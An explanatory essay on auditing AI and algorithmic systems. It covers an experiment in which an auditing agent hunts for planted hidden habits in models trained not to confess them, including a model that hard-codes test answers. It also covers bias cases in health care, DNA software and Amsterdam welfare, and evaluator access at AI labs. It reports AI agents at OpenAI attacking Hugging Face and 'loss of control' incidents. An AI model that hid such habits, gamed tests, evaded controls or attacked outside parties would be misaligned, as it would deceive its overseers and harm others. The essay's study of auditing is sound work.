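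The researchers taught each habit in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that described the model as having the habit. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right.

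| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and giving the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, and writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

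The best three tools also used a second language model to write varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chat alone. None of the three needs access to the audited model's internals. Tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat with the easiest models, but with the models trained more strongly against confessing, auditing with them went slightly worse on average than auditing without any extra tool.

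This seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, who expect auditors to find more with white-box access. Part of the explanation is that the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. The altered activations also often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time on these. A more capable auditor might find more with the same tools.

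"Black-box" access in this experiment also includes more than an ordinary customer gets. Many companies don't let customers give a chatbot raw text outside the chat format or write the start of its reply. Giving a model raw text to continue worked best on the models that had learned their habits from documents, perhaps because documents are raw text. On the models that had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

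The success rates also don't measure false alarms. Every model had a planted habit, and the agent knew this, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. A company could do little with a report of ten suspicions if at least nine were wrong.

Cryptographers have proved that someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a flaw that no auditor could feasibly find, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof relies on standard assumptions about which calculations are infeasible.

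### A health-care model with the wrong target

Systems can also go wrong without sabotage. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The researchers knew what the model had learned to predict and compared its scores with patients' medical records.

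The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The model predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient would be. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on white ones, so the model gave them lower scores than their illnesses justified. With the researchers' correction, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those receiving extra help instead of 17.7%.

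Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the second has trouble getting appointments, so next year the first patient's care will cost $12,000 and the second's $8,000. A perfect model of costs predicts these amounts, and if patients qualify for help at $10,000, only the first gets it. Making the model more accurate can't help the second patient, because both predictions are already right.

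Reading the weights would have shown only how the model estimated costs, while the mistake was the decision to use costs as the target. To find it, the researchers needed to know the target and to have a separate measure of health to compare it with. An auditor with every parameter but no medical records could have suspected the problem but not measured it.

The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the researchers' caution that the findings may not apply elsewhere. The researchers later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. But someone still has to decide what should count as need. A hospital could count a patient's chronic illnesses or estimate the costs that better care would avoid, and these measures might put different patients first.

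### Published statistics and faulty code

When several people have touched an object, the DNA on it is a mixture. Forensic laboratories use software to estimate how much more likely the evidence is if a suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person did. These programs include STRmix, TrueAllele and the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed. They are hand-written statistical programs rather than learned networks, and their developers published the statistics in scientific journals. If known mathematics were enough to make a system transparent, these programs should have been easy cases.

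Defence lawyers still couldn't tell whether the code did what the articles described. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the New York laboratory to let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, examine FST's source code. Adams found that under some conditions the program left part of the DNA data out of its calculation, which the published description had not mentioned. The laboratory defended FST, which it replaced with STRmix in 2017.

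In 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding mistake in STRmix had affected results in 60 criminal cases, though the developers considered the effect small. The company behind TrueAllele opposed handing over its code, arguing that tests on DNA mixtures from known people are a better check. In 2021 an appeals court in New Jersey ruled that a defendant's expert should be allowed to see the code.

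The company is right that a code review doesn't measure accuracy. Adams could show that FST departed from its published method, but measuring how often this led to a wrong result would require running the program on mixtures whose contributors are known. Such tests can also miss a fault that affects only a kind of mixture the testers didn't include. In Creel's terms, the journal articles made the algorithm transparent, but outsiders needed the code to see how the program carried it out.

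Two programs can disagree even when both work as their developers intended. In a New York murder case in 2016, STRmix linked the defendant to a DNA sample while TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, and the judge excluded the STRmix result. Nobody could settle the disagreement by reading the code, because the programs make different assumptions and no one knew for certain whose DNA was in the sample.

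### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Other Dutch authorities had caused scandals with secret or biased systems, and Amsterdam wanted to do better. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that people can see how much each one counts. The model had 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and whether they had received benefits before, but it did not use gender, nationality or age.

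The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city tested the model for bias and consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, among others, and they approved it. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates did not approve it, arguing that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

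The city also gave journalists unusually good access. They received the code, the documentation and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests that the city ran for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

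| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and a larger share of them faced a needless investigation. But its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. Someone could therefore accuse it of bias against either group.

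No adjustment could easily remove both complaints, because the last row is the product of the first two. For Dutch applicants, 34.58% of 39.60% is about 13.7%. Suppose the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to the same 13.70%, while still flagging 53.04% of them. The model would then have been wrong about only 25.8% of the non-Dutch people it flagged, compared with 39.60% of the Dutch, so the gap in the second row would have more than doubled. To make the second and last rows equal across the two groups, the city would have had to flag the same share of each group, even though it believed that more of the non-Dutch applications in this data needed investigating.

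Amsterdam gave priority to the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model with different weights on the past cases, for example giving less weight to cases that had needed investigating when the person had a non-Western nationality. This largely removed the gap in wrongly flagged applicants. But it widened the gap for full-time parents, who were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged.

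In mid-2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but the model mostly led to more, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot.

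Lighthouse Reports can partly explain the extra investigations. More than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. A threshold that suited the training data was therefore too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Anyone with the model could see how it used all 15 inputs, but those inputs don't show who will apply in the future or what investigators will decide about them.

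Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, or 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine even if the model treated men and women alike. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to keep testing for perhaps another year. He acknowledged that the city could not be sure the model wasn't discriminating.

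The journalists' review had limits too. They had to trust the city to run their tests honestly, though they saw no sign that it had altered the numbers. A bigger concern for Lighthouse Reports was that the city, though open and cooperative, couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, because it hadn't kept what it needed to divide the records into the same training and test sets.

The public record is also out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still presents the city's belief from before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. It omits the reason the city dropped the model.

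*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment* also reports that the city returned to its old process, which relied on caseworkers. The city's own tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that the process had its own biases. His point is fair, and the city could investigate those biases with the same measurements it used on the model.

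Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, had the more basic objection that it was wrong to judge people by data about past behaviour, however carefully the city tested the model. An audit can't answer this objection, because it takes the system's purpose as given unless someone makes that purpose one of the criteria. *Seeing without knowing* makes the related argument that people sometimes confuse being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it. The journalists in Amsterdam could see nearly everything about the model, but the city still had to decide whether to use one at all.

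| Review | Access | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care model | Scores, medical records and knowledge of the target | At the same score, Black patients were sicker, because the model predicted costs | Whether the same was true at other hospitals, and how best to measure need |
| DNA-mixture software | Published statistics and, after court orders, source code | FST sometimes left out data, which its published description did not mention | How often the programs gave wrong results in real cases |
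| Smart Check | Code, documents, several versions of the model and group totals from tests that the city ran | The correction for bias did not hold up in the pilot, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases to investigate | Why the bias reversed, and whether a city should score welfare applicants at all |

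## Who is able to check a system

Anyone checking a system needs competence, access, independence and some power, either to publish the findings or to require changes. The journalists who reviewed Amsterdam's welfare model knew how to test it, had its code, didn't work for the city and could publish whatever they found, but only the city could have stopped the pilot.

The skills a checker needs depend on the question. A statistician can measure how early a sepsis model gives its warnings only if a doctor helps her decide when sepsis begins. Few people are qualified to check large language models. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. There are some questions that none of them can answer, such as how a large model works as a whole.

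Outside evaluators need time with a model as well as queries, weights or documents. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release, but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

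A checker can depend on a company for more than money. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could escape human control, takes no payment for its assessments. But METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. NPR reports that METR has acknowledged this encourages it to stay on cordial terms with the companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some of its own people have close personal relationships with them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks such ties are hard to avoid, because people with the right expertise have probably met during their careers.

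Power is often the weakest of the four. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. After a review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models the year before, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR (2025) reported the request and said its conclusions had not changed.

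An evaluator can also refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its list of past work, *Scheming research*. The refusal had no legal effect, and Anthropic released the model.

| Checker | Competence | Access | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | High for their own system | Widest | Low, since the developer can dismiss them | Can change the system if managers agree |
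| Paid outside evaluators | Often high in one speciality | Whatever the contract allows | Limited by the hope of further work | Can publish what the contract allows |
| Government institutes | High in fields such as security | By agreement, or by law in some places | Free of the company's money, but open to political pressure | Depends on the law behind them |
| Academics and journalists | Varies widely | Public models and records, and what the owner shares | Usually high, unless they rely on the owner for funds or data | Can usually publish, but can't require changes |
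| Court-appointed experts | Depends on whom the judge picks | Whatever the court orders | High, since they work for neither side | Advise a court that can act |
| Affected people | Know their own case, but rarely the technology | Their own inputs and results | Separate from the owner, with a stake in the result | Can complain, speak publicly or sue |

Unpaid evaluators such as METR belong near the second row, because they too need the company's permission to see anything private. They can assess models with public weights without the company's involvement, as METR has done with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

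Government institutes have more standing but often rely on voluntary agreements as well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two such agreements, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's specialists found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. They thought at first that the flaws were useless to an attacker and learned otherwise only after further analysis. A team with four days might have stopped at the first conclusion. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and companies are more likely to publicise a collaboration that went well.

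Academics can also learn from what a company doesn't disclose. Stanford researchers score developers on how much they disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scored zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, because it had named only broad categories such as public information on the internet. A low score is evidence about the company's openness but doesn't show whether the model is safe.

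Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint an expert who works for neither side, unlike the defence expert who examined New York's DNA software. A court-appointed expert can have good access to the system and be independent, but only for the questions in the case.

People affected by a system sometimes have evidence that nobody else has. If the Northtown branch's website swaps an applicant's two answers, she knows what she typed, while the lender's records contain only what reached the model. Her complaint can reveal the fault, but someone has to examine the lender's software and records to find out how many other people it affected.

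### Judging a check that one can't do

Most people who rely on a check couldn't have done it themselves. They have to decide which checker to believe, often when two of them disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree, how qualified people rate them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

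A novice often can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound, because it depends on facts she doesn't know. She may still be able to see whether one expert answers another's objections. Judging experts this way is useful but risky, because a practised speaker can seem to win a debate while being wrong. The exchange over the alert threshold of Epic's first sepsis model is easier to follow than most, even for a reader with no medical training.

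Agreement between experts is most informative when they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose two auditors each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If they work independently, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4%, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is 64/68, or about 94%. If the second auditor copies the first, the chance stays at 80%.

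Real cases usually fall in between. Several reviewers approved Amsterdam's model, but they all did so before the city had tried it on new applications. Their approvals shared a weakness that adding another reviewer at that stage wouldn't have removed.

Replication is a better check than endorsement because someone repeats the work, ideally with new data, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's model. A second team that only reruns the same program on the same records can catch a coding mistake, but any errors in the records will also affect its results.

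Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can go outside and see whether an eclipse happens when he predicted. An AI evaluator can earn a reputation the same way, by predicting failures that people later observe. Earning one for reports that found no problem is much harder, because a hidden fault may not come to light for years, if ever. Exercises with planted flaws help because the organisers know the right answer from the start.

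A company benefits from a favourable report on its model, while a campaigner or a dismissed employee may benefit from a damning one. Such an interest doesn't make a checker's statement false, but it is a reason to look for support elsewhere. A statement counts for more when it harms the speaker's own side, as when two of the people behind Andreessen Horowitz's claim admitted it was wrong.

### Six days at OpenAI

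In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Mother Jones reports that they first had only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

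According to METR's August report, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three researchers had divided these up and each spent six eight-hour days doing nothing but reading, they would have had about seven seconds per item.

They therefore gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' results often lacked key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand and oversee what AI systems do when many of them work together.

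The weakness affects some findings more than others. If an AI agent reports that a message shows the attackers planning something, a researcher can open the message and check. But if it reports that nothing else in the files matters, she would have to read them all to be sure. She can read a random sample to estimate how often the agent misses something important, though this won't tell her what it missed in the rest.

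It also matters who is describing the review. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, and its article is sharply critical. But the magazine quotes the researchers' own report on the main limitation, and the researchers had no obvious reason to make their work look less reliable than it was.

Outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model its staff use. An evaluator has to work inside the company to check these procedures.

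### The November agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four have different tasks and work on different terms.

Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during use inside OpenAI, and whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would notice it. The team will get relevant code, datasets and training results, and can query intermediate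 versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

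*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what it learns in those interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish from the interviews.

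Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will study the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. The work lasts six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

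METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it will see intermediate versions of the model and OpenAI's monitoring records. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not yet on its scope.

This is less than METR proposed in October. It wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that outsiders would ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code. Thezvi reports that METR also asked to analyse incidents inside the company and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed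 scope was narrower than the proposal.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its tools to monitor the training of OpenAI's models and fix unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to helping the developer than to checking it.

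### Anthropic's arrangement

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture is a consulting firm that also has a deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest, according to NPR.

In October Anthropic also gave METR access, on broader terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

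METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has set up two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models subvert their controls | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
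| Access | Code, data and models that bear on agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Roughly that of a risk assessor at Anthropic |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
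| What the assessor can say about the gaps | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | What kind of material is missing, and whether the removal was justified |

As written, METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of the three, but the first result shows that they still leave the company a lot of control over the published evidence. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

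A short list of exceptions can have this effect if the question is about the information being withheld. How fast a laboratory is improving its models, for example, depends much more on its research methods than on its customer data. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a different subject, the risk of AI agents running out of control inside four companies. There, METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

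Readers of the November assessment therefore can't check most of the reasoning. They know that evidence is missing, because METR had the right to say so and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. But they have to judge the conclusions largely by METR's record and interests, as Goldman's novice would. METR also warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

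### Critics, and the case for secrecy

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an outsider might find problems that nobody had thought to mention.

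Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired agree with her. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retract quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that before he left he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

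thezvi reports that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. They may hold a grudge, but they also knew how the company dealt with evaluators. Their main claim doesn't depend on their word, because Transluce's own announcement confirms that it won't have employee-like access. thezvi thinks the firings, justified or not, could make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

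He also points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission, because a study of a training run can reveal that a model misbehaved, but someone else would have to check whether the staff followed the company's rules when they noticed.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models is also a drawback. If Apollo is right that the Hugging Face incident arose well before release, the public will learn least about the stage at which it happened. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that has some authority inside the organisation, though outsiders may not find out how the committee responds.

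OpenAI answers that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

The number of evaluators is a problem at Anthropic too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Krell replies that large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He would still rather have the six than none,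 and he regards the arrangement as a pilot.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If an evaluator finds a way to make a model help with a dangerous task, publishing the exact steps would help people misuse it. Customers' data should stay private, and a company can fairly protect methods that took years to develop. Anthropic's reason for its redactions also has some force on safety grounds, because a report on how to speed up AI research could lead other companies to go faster. A company also needs to know that evaluators won't leak its weights. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside the company helps with this, since evaluators can get deeper access under stronger security controls.

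The harder problem is that the company usually decides what counts as a secret. An opinion article in Financial Express, by a start-up investor, proposes giving that decision to an independent reviewer with security expertise. The company could correct factual errors and point out material that would create a security risk, but the reviewer would decide what to leave out. The published version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and a record of any serious disagreement. This would make it harder to withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, but the reviewer would need the same four qualities as the evaluator, and people with those qualities are already scarce.

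GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to raise serious concerns. A six-week pilot falls far short of that. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### What the law requires

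Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no such laws existed, though Illinois's SB 315, a measure on outside audits, may be an exception.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does little to change who can check a system. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty. It may still have had some influence, since ITPro quotes OpenAI's statement that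 the November assessments support its commitments under the accord.

Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations that certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury caused by a certified model could then have used the certificate in its defence. This would have given companies a reason to seek an outside check, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, as proposed, would have auditors register with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. A register would help people find out who an auditor is, but it wouldn't give the auditor access to anything.

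The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, though it doesn't require large developers to hire outside evaluators. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if a model may pose a risk on a very large scale, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access to the model, including source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

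In principle, experts appointed by the Commission could satisfy all four conditions. They don't need the developer's permission, and the Commission can act on what they find. But the Commission has to recruit them from the same small field as everyone else.

Courts can also force a company to disclose records. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI can contest that claim. Each side in a US lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other, so the state's lawyers may get to read internal messages that none of OpenAI's four assessors can see.
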